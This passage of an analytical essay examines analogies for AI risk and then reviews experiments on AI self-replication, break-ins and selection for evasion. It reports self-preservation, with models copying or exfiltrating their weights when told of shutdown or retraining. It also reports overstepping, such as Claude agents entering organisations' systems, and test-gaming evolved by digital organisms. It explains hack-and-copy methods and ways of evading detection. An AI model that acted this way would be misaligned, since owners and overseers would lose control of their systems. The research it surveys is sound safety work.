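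His complaint applies equally to reassuring comparisons. Someone who picks the friendly retriever has no better evidence than someone who picks the dangerous chimpanzee. Calling AI "just a tool" has the same fault, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for ways around obstacles, which a hammer doesn't do.

Comparing retrievers and chimpanzees feature by feature is more useful than replacing one analogy with the other. Breeders have made retrievers gentle, but nobody has done the same with chimpanzees. The important question for AI is therefore how well developers can select and train for good behaviour. Boudry and his critics disagree about this, and a comparison with either animal can't settle it.

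Barnett wants people to replace most analogies with specific arguments about AI. He also describes the future he expects, in which people inspect, select and work alongside AI systems that have learned from human data. He says this is a picture rather than an argument, but also calls it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reader objected that this extrapolation rests on intuition too, since nobody can yet study future systems, and that an analogy at least lets other people see the reasoning.

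### When direct evidence should replace a comparison

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post on an online forum, criticises a popular argument that compares AI training with evolution. The argument is that evolution favoured people who spread their genes, yet few people make that their aim, so AI systems may also fail to adopt the aims their developers train them to have. The post also suggests when people should stop relying on analogies.

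The post compares this with predicting the casualties of a war. Most wars have fewer than a million, which is a reasonable starting point for guessing about the next one. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war this way, because even poor evidence about that war is far better than an average of other wars. Similarly, broad comparisons with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now examine how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations.

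Direct evidence from AI systems has already corrected one expectation based on animals. In 2015, the post's author expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have obvious goals, because intelligent animals do. Chatbots later held intelligent conversations with little sign of goals, although agents built on similar models now pursue assigned tasks for days.

The author also points out that evolution selects genes, which build a brain that then learns from its surroundings, whereas AI training adjusts the network itself. Evolution's failure to give people a particular aim is therefore weak evidence that developers will fail to give one to an AI.

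This is a good objection to using evolution to predict how often training will fail. But the war example also shows why comparisons still have some use. Many warnings are about AI systems that don't exist yet, and predicting their behaviour is more like predicting the next war than measuring the present one. Experiments on current models are still better evidence than the history of animals, though those experiments become less reliable as the systems change. A commenter on the post also defended evolution as one piece of evidence for the more general claim that knowing a system does well in training doesn't tell you how it does so or what it will do elsewhere.

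### The defence of limited comparisons

The most persistent reply to Manheim came from a commenter named Steve, who objected to adding up the similarities between two things and subtracting the differences. He said it was meaningless to ask whether he and Manheim were more alike than different. They are very similar if the subject is how the heart works across the animal kingdom, and probably quite different if the subject is their taste in films. He argued that a difference matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is using the comparison to make.

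Steve also argued that nobody can explain anything new without comparisons. Even saying that AI runs on computer chips makes listeners think of other things that run on chips, which will mislead them in some ways. One comparison he considered sound was that society can let millions of hobbyists invent programming languages, but not new viruses or new ways of enriching uranium. A speaker could use this to introduce the argument that AI belongs in the second group, but the evidence would still have to come from the explanation that follows.

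Manheim agreed that people need analogies, and said he was criticizing general claims that leave out the specifics. He suggested adding "often" to his title, which Steve thought was an improvement. They still disagreed about how people use comparisons in practice. Manheim had seen careless ones mislead people, and wanted those who explain AI risk to the public to stop using them as shortcuts.

A comparison can also be useful for the differences it reveals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, found that they use the analogy for several purposes that don't rely on similarity. Manheim's own post is an example from biology. By asking what an AI system would attack in place of a body, he identified a problem that someone studying AI alone might have missed.

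### How metaphors influence policy

Manheim's worry about careless comparisons is more serious if those comparisons affect laws. Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), including as an organism, an animal, a tool and an evolutionary process. Each draws attention to different problems. Officials who think of AI as an animal may ask who is liable when it hurts someone, or whether it deserves protection from abuse, while those who think of it as a tool are more likely to ask whether it is reliable.

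Maas argues that metaphors can influence which inventions people fund, which risks researchers study, what reaches the political agenda, which solutions officials consider and how courts apply the law. In one copyright dispute, artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others compared the software to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would suggest that training on pictures is legal. Maas also describes how the American military came to treat "cyberspace" as another place to fight, like land or sea, and set up a separate command for it.

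These cases show that people use metaphors in arguments, but are weaker evidence that the metaphors changed the outcome. The military had other reasons to prepare for attacks on computers, and the artists would have objected to the use of their work whatever they called the software.

Maas advises policymakers to ask which features a metaphor emphasises, which it hides, and what other metaphors would fit the same features, but he doesn't recommend a single best one. He says a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable advice about choosing words, but a prediction about AI based on a metaphor can be wrong.

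### Whether a metaphor changes readers' minds

Psychologists have tested the effect of metaphors more directly. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others proposed social reforms such as better education. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them.

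In a second experiment, changing a single word, "beast" or "virus", produced a similar difference, 71% against 54%. The effect disappeared when people gave a synonym for the word and then read a report without the metaphor. In a further experiment, people chose which part of the problem to investigate, and the metaphor made no difference if it came at the end of the report.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) did not reproduce the effect. The researchers added a version of the report that called crime simply a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked participants for their views before they read anything. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used. The first three experiments were too small to detect a weak effect reliably, but the fourth was large enough.

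Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one of the answers had changed. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, Americans' rating of neighbourhood watch schemes had fallen from 59 to 37 by 2014. When the two psychologists counted these schemes as reform, they found an effect in the data from Steen's fourth experiment too. Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is not very convincing on its own, but they have better evidence from a new experiment, in which they left out the disputed answer and still found an effect. Metaphors probably do influence opinions about crime, but the effect is too weak to show up in every way of measuring it.

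A recent experiment found little evidence that describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about language models or about systems that recommend films and products. Some versions described the software in human terms, such as how models "think", while others referred to the "mechanisms" behind them. Before and after the reading, the researchers asked about 13 matters, including who is responsible for harm and whether people could lose control of AI. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of these matters and was inconclusive on the other.

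Another group of 97 people read articles that warned explicitly about catastrophic risks. They came to see AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing, but their fear of losing control did not clearly change. The result about society is more reliable because Hou and colleagues asked the same question both times. The questions about testing were different the second time, which could explain some of the drop in confidence.

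The substance of a text therefore seems to affect readers more than human-sounding words do, at least after one reading. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect, and some effects may depend on what readers are asked. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that wording that presents an AI as the one acting affects whom people hold responsible. None of these experiments tested the effect of calling AI a virus. The crime studies make it plausible that the word could have some influence on policy preferences, but they don't justify assuming that it alone would frighten people into supporting strict laws.

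### Two sentences about AI and viruses

Manheim strongly opposes, for example, the claim that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". He is right about this claim, because it doesn't specify any feature that AI shares with pathogens, and pathogens differ so much that governments don't regulate them all the same way. Governments allow only two laboratories to keep the smallpox virus, while cold viruses circulate freely. Comparing AI with smallpox would therefore lead to a different policy than comparing it with a cold, and the claim gives no reason to prefer either policy.

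He accepts a narrower claim, that AI is worrying because its progress is exponential and COVID-19 taught people to intervene early. But the two kinds of growth are different. COVID-19 spread because each infected person could infect others, so early action meant fewer cases to find and isolate, whereas AI progress has no cases to isolate. Early action on AI might still be wise, for instance because laws take years to pass, but the pandemic is poor evidence for that.

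The objection does not apply to a more careful claim, such as "If an AI program copied itself from one computer to another, as a virus passes between people, removing it would be easier in the first days than a month later." A program that doubled every three days would have about a thousand times as many copies after 30 days. This reasoning depends only on copies making more copies, so it doesn't matter that the virus spreads through bodies and the program through computers. It also passes Barnett's test, because replacing the virus with rabbits or pondweed would lead to the same conclusion. However, evidence about viruses cannot show whether any AI program can spread like this.

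## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running

By 1980, people were writing computer viruses for the Apple II, an early home computer, although they didn't yet call them that. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes how the programs got their name. The science fiction writer David Gerrold used "virus" for unwanted computer code in stories that became a novel in 1972. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student in California, showed his class a small program that reproduced itself, and his adviser, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a virus.

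The name "computer virus" fits because the program inserts itself into a larger one. When someone runs the larger program, the computer also follows the virus's instructions and makes more copies of it. Most viruses were 200 to 4,000 bytes long, or at most a page or two of text. A worm, such as the one Robert Morris released in 1988, travels between computers without altering other programs.

### Spafford's test of computer viruses

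Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, compared computer viruses with a list of nine properties of living things and found that they fit several of them well. A computer virus contains a description of itself, reacts to its surroundings, usually stops working if someone removes a part, and can work on many different machines. The number of infected systems was also roughly doubling each year.

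But he decided that computer viruses had no metabolism, because the computer uses the electricity and would use just as much running a game. He also questioned whether they reproduced, since the computer does the copying. If that counted as reproduction, he wrote, the blueprints for a photocopier would also reproduce if someone built the machine and used it to copy them.

These two objections apply equally to biological viruses, which have no metabolism and rely on a cell to copy them. A more important difference is that biological viruses evolve. Spafford found that programmers were the only source of change in computer viruses. Programmers designed some viruses to scramble their own code each time they spread, to get past antivirus scanners, but the scrambling didn't change what the viruses did. Two strains of a Macintosh virus did combine into something new, but the result usually couldn't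 spread further.

After Spafford wrote, people still made most of the changes to malicious programs. When the ILOVEYOU worm spread by email in 2000, others edited it and released their own versions. Other criminals built variants of Mirai, a program that took over cameras and home routers in 2016, after its creators published the code. Copying errors occasionally mattered too. In the 1990s, faults in Microsoft Word damaged some of the viruses in its documents, and a few of the damaged versions could still spread.

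Spafford could imagine a computer virus that evolved, but he expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than the programs it infected and doubted that enough computers could run it. AI models are that large. One model in a recent experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 30 million times as much as a 4,000-byte virus. Unlike such a virus, the model can change its methods without a programmer's help, but it has to find a computer big enough to run on.

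### What a copy needs

Copying a file of weights is only one part of self-replication, because the copy also needs a computer to run on. The requirements beyond copying the file resemble what a virus needs from a cell.

| | A virus | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It carries its own genes | It has to move its weights and the software that runs them and connects them to tools |
| Machinery | It uses the cell's equipment for building proteins | It needs a computer with enough memory, usually one with graphics chips |
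| Energy | It uses the cell's energy | It uses electricity that the computer's owner pays for |
| A way in | It needs a molecule on the cell's surface to attach to | It needs a password, a security flaw or money to rent a machine |
| Opposition | The host's defences | The machine's owner, or the company that rents it out |

Computing power is the closest thing an AI system has to metabolism. Spafford's objection still holds, because the computer converts the electricity into activity. But his point about constant energy use is out of date, since a modern graphics chip draws several times as much power when it runs a model as when it is idle. Graphics chips are also expensive, so their owners have good reason to check who is using them. An owner who notices an unauthorised model can switch off the machine.

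Owners don't always notice quickly what AI agents are doing on their computers. OpenAI controlled the computers that ran the agents in the Hugging Face attack, yet it didn't connect the agents to the attack until a week after the attack ended.

An AI program could also do its computing on the machines it infects. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a prototype in his newsletter, Import AI. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and two other organisations built a virus that breaks into computers and runs an AI model on their graphics chips. The model then works out how to infect more machines.

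Some agents could spread without copying any model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents such as those built with OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model memory and tools. A set of text files distinguishes one of these agents from another, and at about 50 kilobytes it would fit on almost any computer. In a reply to a reader, the post's author adds that such agents would at first probably send their requests to a commercial model over the internet. The company that owns the model could then stop all the copies by closing the accounts they use, provided it could tell them from its customers.

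### Experiments in which researchers provided the access

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two AI models could copy themselves. They ran ten trials with each model. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a working copy in five trials and Alibaba's in nine.

BGR's main objection was that the models had only followed orders. A forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, found statistical gaps in the research and noted that the copies ran on a separate file system, which is much easier to reach than a stranger's computer. Ten trials are also too few for an exact estimate, since five successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 24% and 76%.

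The Fudan team then tested a much larger set of 32 models, giving each ten trials (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). They told each model to replicate itself but not how to do it. The model had to transfer its files to a target that it could already log in to, install any missing software, and start both the copy and the program that turns it into an agent. A trial counted as a success only if the copy was running and answered new requests.

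Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. Some of the other 21 may also be able to copy themselves, because a model that succeeds one time in five has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. The researchers ran the tests in isolated software environments on their own server, so no model had to find a computer or break into one.

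The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test called RepliBench in 2025 that breaks self-replication into smaller skills, such as renting computers, stealing model weights and keeping a copy running. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. AISI concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication. They could start copies on rented computers and steal weights that had only simple protection, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that companies run on new customers and setting up copies that would last.

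The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when AISI allowed it ten attempts at each task. A model can pass 50% over ten attempts even if each attempt has only a 7% chance of working. A failed attempt might also alert the owner to a program that is trying to spread unnoticed.

AISI warned that a model able to do each part might not be able to do the whole task. For example, a model with an 80% chance of completing each of eight steps, and no chance to retry, has only a 17% chance of completing all eight.

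### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research combined hacking and self-copying in one experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). An agent received a single instruction to break into a computer and install a working AI model there. The target ran a website with one deliberate security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details, copy the weights and software, and start the model. The success rate rose sharply from one generation of models to the next.

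| Model doing the work | Released | Working copies, in runs where it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, an increase far too large to be due to chance. But some of the figures depend on whether refusals count as failures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting these as failures would reduce its success rate to 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused only four times, and its success rate would still be 72%.

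Air and colleagues had Claude copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than its own, which Anthropic keeps on its own systems. When Qwen did the copying itself, it succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Qwen would also make any later copies in a chain started by Claude, so Claude's 81% success rate is a poor guide to how well those copies would spread.

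The open-weight models did copy their own weights. A smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, using a single graphics chip. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a computer in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues had prepared all the machines and stopped the experiment after the third new copy.

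Real targets would be harder to break into than the experimental machines, which had no defences beyond the flawed website and stored login details in places where websites rarely keep them. The agents also had the target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding computers with suitable graphics chips that an agent could reach and break into.

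Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that such transfers are detectable but note that AI companies move large models around all the time. An AI company could therefore miss a transfer that would be obvious on the network of a school or a dentist.

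### Anthropic's study of small models

A smaller model would have less data to move and could run on more machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported tests of whether AI could spread through cheap household devices connected to the internet. They concluded that small models might be only months away from being able to do this.

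华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a test of computing power in which the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at $55 each, set them up themselves, and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second. At that rate, if a model had to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands to copy itself, the writing alone would take about a day and a half.

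In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get a second model running on unfamiliar machines. It succeeded on eight of nine kinds of hardware, including a Mac and a computer with a powerful graphics card as well as household gadgets. Ordinary malware usually works only on the kinds of device its author prepared it for, but a model that can read error messages and try something else could spread to other kinds too.

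The most complete test used GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from China, to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across eight machines. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. But the machines were rented from Google's cloud service, 华尔街见闻 reports. GLM-5.2 was also spreading a smaller model rather than itself, much as Claude had spread Qwen. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers left out the break-in step because earlier work had shown that small models could exploit security flaws.

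The three tests show separate abilities, and no television box infected another in any of them. Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, a model would still have to manage the break-in, and it is unclear whether it could do the work at 0.39 tokens a second. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiments.

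The researchers also let instances leave notes for their successors about what had worked and what had failed. The 9-billion-parameter model's success rate in setting up AI on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later. Its weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes. Successors inherited what earlier instances had learned, which doesn't happen with ordinary computer viruses. Whether copies would evolve also depends on which ones people remove.

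Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a stronger claim a month earlier. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), he said that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of devices under someone else's control.

Criminals have already captured devices on a large scale. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that one recent botnet, Kimwolf, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that a botnet of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips. Renting 40 such chips would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. The main advantage of the captured devices would be that no single owner could switch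 them all off.

Zhou and Freeman's own description is more modest than Amodei's. They imagine a slow "digital slime mold" running on badly protected devices. They also consider a more capable model that breaks into data centres, but their experiments did not demonstrate this.

### Whether models copy themselves without being asked

In nearly all these tests, people told the models to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the tendency to try, and they measured only the ability. Most of the evidence on the tendency comes from other experiments, in which researchers gave the models a reason to copy themselves.

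Pan and colleagues gave some systems an unrelated task and signs that people intended to shut them down. In some trials the system copied itself first so it could continue pursuing its long-term goal, as instrumental convergence would predict. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

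AISI has not seen models spontaneously try to copy themselves in its tests, although their scores on its measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models therefore seem to try mainly when something in the situation gives them a reason. This is only partly reassuring, because a criminal can give them a reason in one sentence. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove that training.

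While these abilities were improving, two leading companies gave them less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as grounds for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category that doesn't delay a model's release.

### Working out the reproduction number

A program that can copy itself will keep spreading only if its reproduction number, R, is above 1. In the simplest case,

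R = *L* / *T*

where *L* is the average time a copy lasts and *T* is the average time it takes to make a new one.

Suppose that a copy makes a new one every 5 days and lasts for 4. R is then 0.8. These are averages, so some copies survive long enough to reproduce, but too few to keep the population going. One founder leaves an average of 0.8 copies, those leave 0.64, and so on. The total, including the founder, is

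1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If copies last 10 days instead, R is 2. Each day the population gains about 20% in new copies and loses about 10%, so it grows by about 10% a day and doubles in about 7 days. Ten weeks after the founder starts, there would be about a thousand copies on average.

Luck matters a great deal at the beginning. Even when R is 2, a program that starts as a single copy has a one-in-two chance of dying out if copies are made and removed at random, because someone may remove the first few before they reproduce. If it starts as ten copies, the chance that all ten lineages die out is about one in a thousand. A criminal can avoid most of that risk by releasing the program on many machines at once.

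Notes like those in Anthropic's experiment could also push R above 1. Raising the success rate from 45% to 84% nearly doubles the number of successful attempts. If each attempt takes the same time and nothing else changes, an R of 0.6 becomes 1.1, and a shrinking population starts to grow.

### What has been measured outside the laboratory

Removal time for ordinary malicious software is the best measured of these quantities. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that when internet providers isolated networks infected with Mirai, they cleaned up 92% of the infections within 14 days. If removal went on at a steady rate, the average infection lasted about five and a half days. At that removal rate, a program whose copies each made a new copy every 5 days would have an R of 1.1, and the number of copies would double in about five weeks.

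That estimate might not apply to AI. Providers can isolate only the infections they know about, so undetected ones would last longer. Mirai disappeared when someone restarted the device, whereas an AI program stored on the device might start again. But a television box constantly running a language model might become so slow that its owner would throw it away.

Air and colleagues use a different figure, the 10 days that companies typically took to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. They compare this with the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took in their experiment, and conclude that copies could appear faster than people could remove them. Dividing 10 days by an hour gives an R of 240. But the hour doesn't include the time spent finding suitable machines, which they expect to be the hardest step. If a copy needed three weeks to find its next target,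 R would be about 0.5.

Nobody has measured that search time for an AI program outside a laboratory. Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a population on household devices would double in days is a projection. So nobody yet knows the real-world value of R for AI, or even whether it would be above or below 1.

As of mid-October 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of an AI model spreading its own weights from one stranger's computer to another. The Gulf News article *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed its experiments had not shown a rogue AI spreading through real household devices.

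The closest real events to self-replication were break-ins. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and entered three organisations' systems without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also got into real systems and worked together on a far larger scale than in any replication experiment. But OpenAI had launched those agents and supplied their computing power, so they never had to find another computer to run on.

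## Whether selection would favour AI systems that escape control

If AI programs did spread between strangers' computers, people would try to delete them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this with using antibiotics. They warn that "unless control is perfect", as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts it, deletion would favour the copies best able to escape. *Evolving AI* (2026), a post on The NESS blog, makes the stronger claim that evolving AI is essentially impossible to control.

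### How antibiotics select for resistant bacteria

Penicillin kills bacteria by interfering with their cell walls. Some bacteria carry a gene for an enzyme that breaks penicillin apart. When a patient takes the drug, most cells without the enzyme die, while cells that have it go on dividing, with less competition for food and space. Their daughter cells inherit the gene, so the drug works less well the next time.

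A drug doesn't have to cause the change that protects a cell from it. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this with bacteria and a virus that kills them. They grew many separate cultures, each from a small number of cells, and then added the virus. Most cultures had few survivors or none, and some had a great many. If contact with the virus had made cells resistant, the number should have been about the same in every culture. The variation is what one would expect if the mutations had arisen by chance before the virus was added, early in some cultures and late or never in others.

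Such rare accidents are enough because bacteria are so numerous. If a protective mutation arises once in 100 million cell divisions, an infection of ten billion bacteria will probably include a hundred or more resistant cells before treatment begins. If protective changes were equally rare in a population of 10,000 AI copies, it would take about 10,000 generations to produce one. But AI systems can change in other ways, so the next question is what would happen if some copies already had a protective trait.

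### Three purges of a million copies

Suppose that 1,000,000 copies of an AI program are running without permission. Of these, 100 are instructed to run only at night, when the computer's owner is less likely to notice, and any copies made from them inherit that instruction. Each purge removes 99% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the evasive ones. The table gives the expected numbers both if no copy reproduces and if the survivors multiply tenfold after each purge.

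| | Ordinary, no regrowth | Evasive, no regrowth | Ordinary, tenfold regrowth | Evasive, tenfold regrowth | Evasive share in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one purge | 9,999 | 50 | 99,990 | 500 | 0.5% |
| After two | 100 | 25 | 9,999 | 2,500 | 20% |
| After three | 1 | 12 or 13 | 1,000 | 12,500 | 93% |

An evasive copy is 50 times as likely as an ordinary one to survive a purge, so each purge multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by 50. Regrowth doesn't change the share of each type, but it greatly increases the danger. Without regrowth, the purges leave only about 13 copies out of a million, and after ten purges there would be about a 90% chance that no evasive copy remained.

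With tenfold regrowth, the total falls to about 12,500 copies after two purges, so anyone counting only the total would think the purges were working. The total then rises to more than 1.5 million after six purges, and nearly all of those copies are evasive.

The calculation also shows that "unless control is perfect" is too strong. Half of the evasive copies survive each purge, so their number grows only if the survivors more than double before the next purge. If they multiply by less than that, they die out too. People therefore need to remove the most evasive variant faster than it reproduces, which keeps its reproduction number below 1. This is demanding, especially if even more evasive variants appear in the meantime.

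Hiding may also slow a program's growth. Many resistant bacteria grow more slowly than ordinary ones when no drug is present, for instance because they use energy to run pumps that expel the drug. A program that runs only at night likewise has less time to copy itself. If that reduced its growth between purges from tenfold to less than twofold, it would die out despite being harder to remove.

### When purges don't breed resistance

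If no copy has an evasive trait at the start and none acquires one, the purges cannot select for it. Three purges leave about one ordinary copy, and a fourth will probably remove it. A larger population is more likely to include a rare trait. If one copy in 10,000 has the trait, a million copies will almost certainly include some that do, but a group of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none.

Selection also requires survivors to pass on whatever saved them. Some bacteria survive an antibiotic because they happen to be dormant when it arrives. Biologists call these cells persisters, and their descendants are generally as vulnerable as the original population. An AI program could similarly survive a purge because the laptop it was on was switched off. Its copies would go to other machines, most of them switched on, so the next purge would work as well as the last.

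Removing every copy at once also prevents selection, since nothing is left to reproduce. A company could do this if all the copies depended on its model and it could block them together. It would be much harder if the copies carried their own weights and ran on thousands of separately owned machines.

The comparison with antibiotics supports the prediction that if some copies of an AI system evade removal, pass on that ability and reproduce quickly enough between purges, evasive copies will come to outnumber the rest, whether or not any of them has a goal of surviving.

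### Evasion in digital evolution

Researchers have watched self-copying programs evolve in artificial worlds, where they can check whether selection produces evasion. In Tierra, Tom Ray's world of competing programs, thousands of different programs descended from a single ancestor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that they competed for processor time and memory. Some were parasites, but their advantage didn't last long. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) recounts that hyper-parasites evolved, which used the parasites' own method against them to copy themselves.

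Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve, but it doesn't directly test what happens when someone tries to control reproduction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an experiment that comes closer. It used Avida, a similar system in which each program, or digital organism, has its own memory and can earn extra processing time by performing logical tasks. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, and to do so he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster.

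Ofria had the system pause after each mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

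Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the tasks afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and immediately deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

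This is good evidence for the mechanism that worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Selection produced organisms that behaved differently in the test than in normal conditions, even though they had no understanding of the test. The case is also an example of control that was imperfect at first but later worked. However, Ofria could see every organism's ancestors and delete any organism at once, which nobody could do with AI programs scattered over strangers' computers.

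Evasion of this kind doesn't require programs that copy themselves. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, breeds program variants according to how many tests they pass. In one case a variant deleted the files that contained the correct answers. With those files missing, the researchers' test gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others. GenProg was a breeder scenario throughout, and changing the test or banning the behaviour solved such problems. The collection shows that experienced researchers failed to foresee this cheating, but not how often selection produces it, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 stories for being surprising.

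Selection for survival can also favour systems that delay their own end. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) placed small neural networks in old video games. A network had a chance of copying itself at every step while it stayed alive, and points earned no reward. In Space Invaders, shooting the last alien ended the game, which counted as death. The networks that came to dominate the population destroyed every alien except one, then kept dodging its shots. In Pong, they found a position from which the ball went back and forth forever.

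Like Russell's coffee robot, those networks didn't need a fear of death. They also couldn't reason about how to survive. Networks that happened to prolong the game left more copies. However, this result depends on the researchers' choice to let networks that lived longer reproduce more. That rule doesn't apply when a company deletes each agent after its task is done and launches new ones according to how well earlier agents worked.

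### How small these worlds are

The programs in these experiments are tiny and run in environments built for them. *Is information a selectable trait?* describes Avida as a virtual environment inside ordinary desktop computers. In the paper's experiments, resources never ran out, and organisms earned rewards for nine kinds of logical operation. Schmidgall and Hays used a row of 32 cells, each with room for one network.

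Schmidgall also built programs that used a neural network to write out their own code. At most 16 could run at once. Over 500 programs, the average time to make a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. But mutation could change only a few settings, such as the size of the network and how quickly it learned, so the programs could get faster at copying themselves but couldn't acquire a different activity.

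Ray also designed Tierra's programming language so that mutated programs would often still run. Ordinary software is much more fragile, and a random change to it usually has no effect or causes a fault. The organisms in Tierra and Avida didn't need to find a computer, pay for electricity or get past a password. These worlds show what selection does once programs can reproduce and vary freely, but not how easily an AI system would reach that position outside a laboratory.

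### Copying that starts from random code

Ray's experiments and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether copying could begin without one. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a very simple programming language. The system repeatedly joined two programs, ran them as one, and separated them again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, so most runs changed something. Nobody scored the programs or selected the best.

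Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 experiments. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation, so they concluded that self-copying arose mainly from programs modifying one another.

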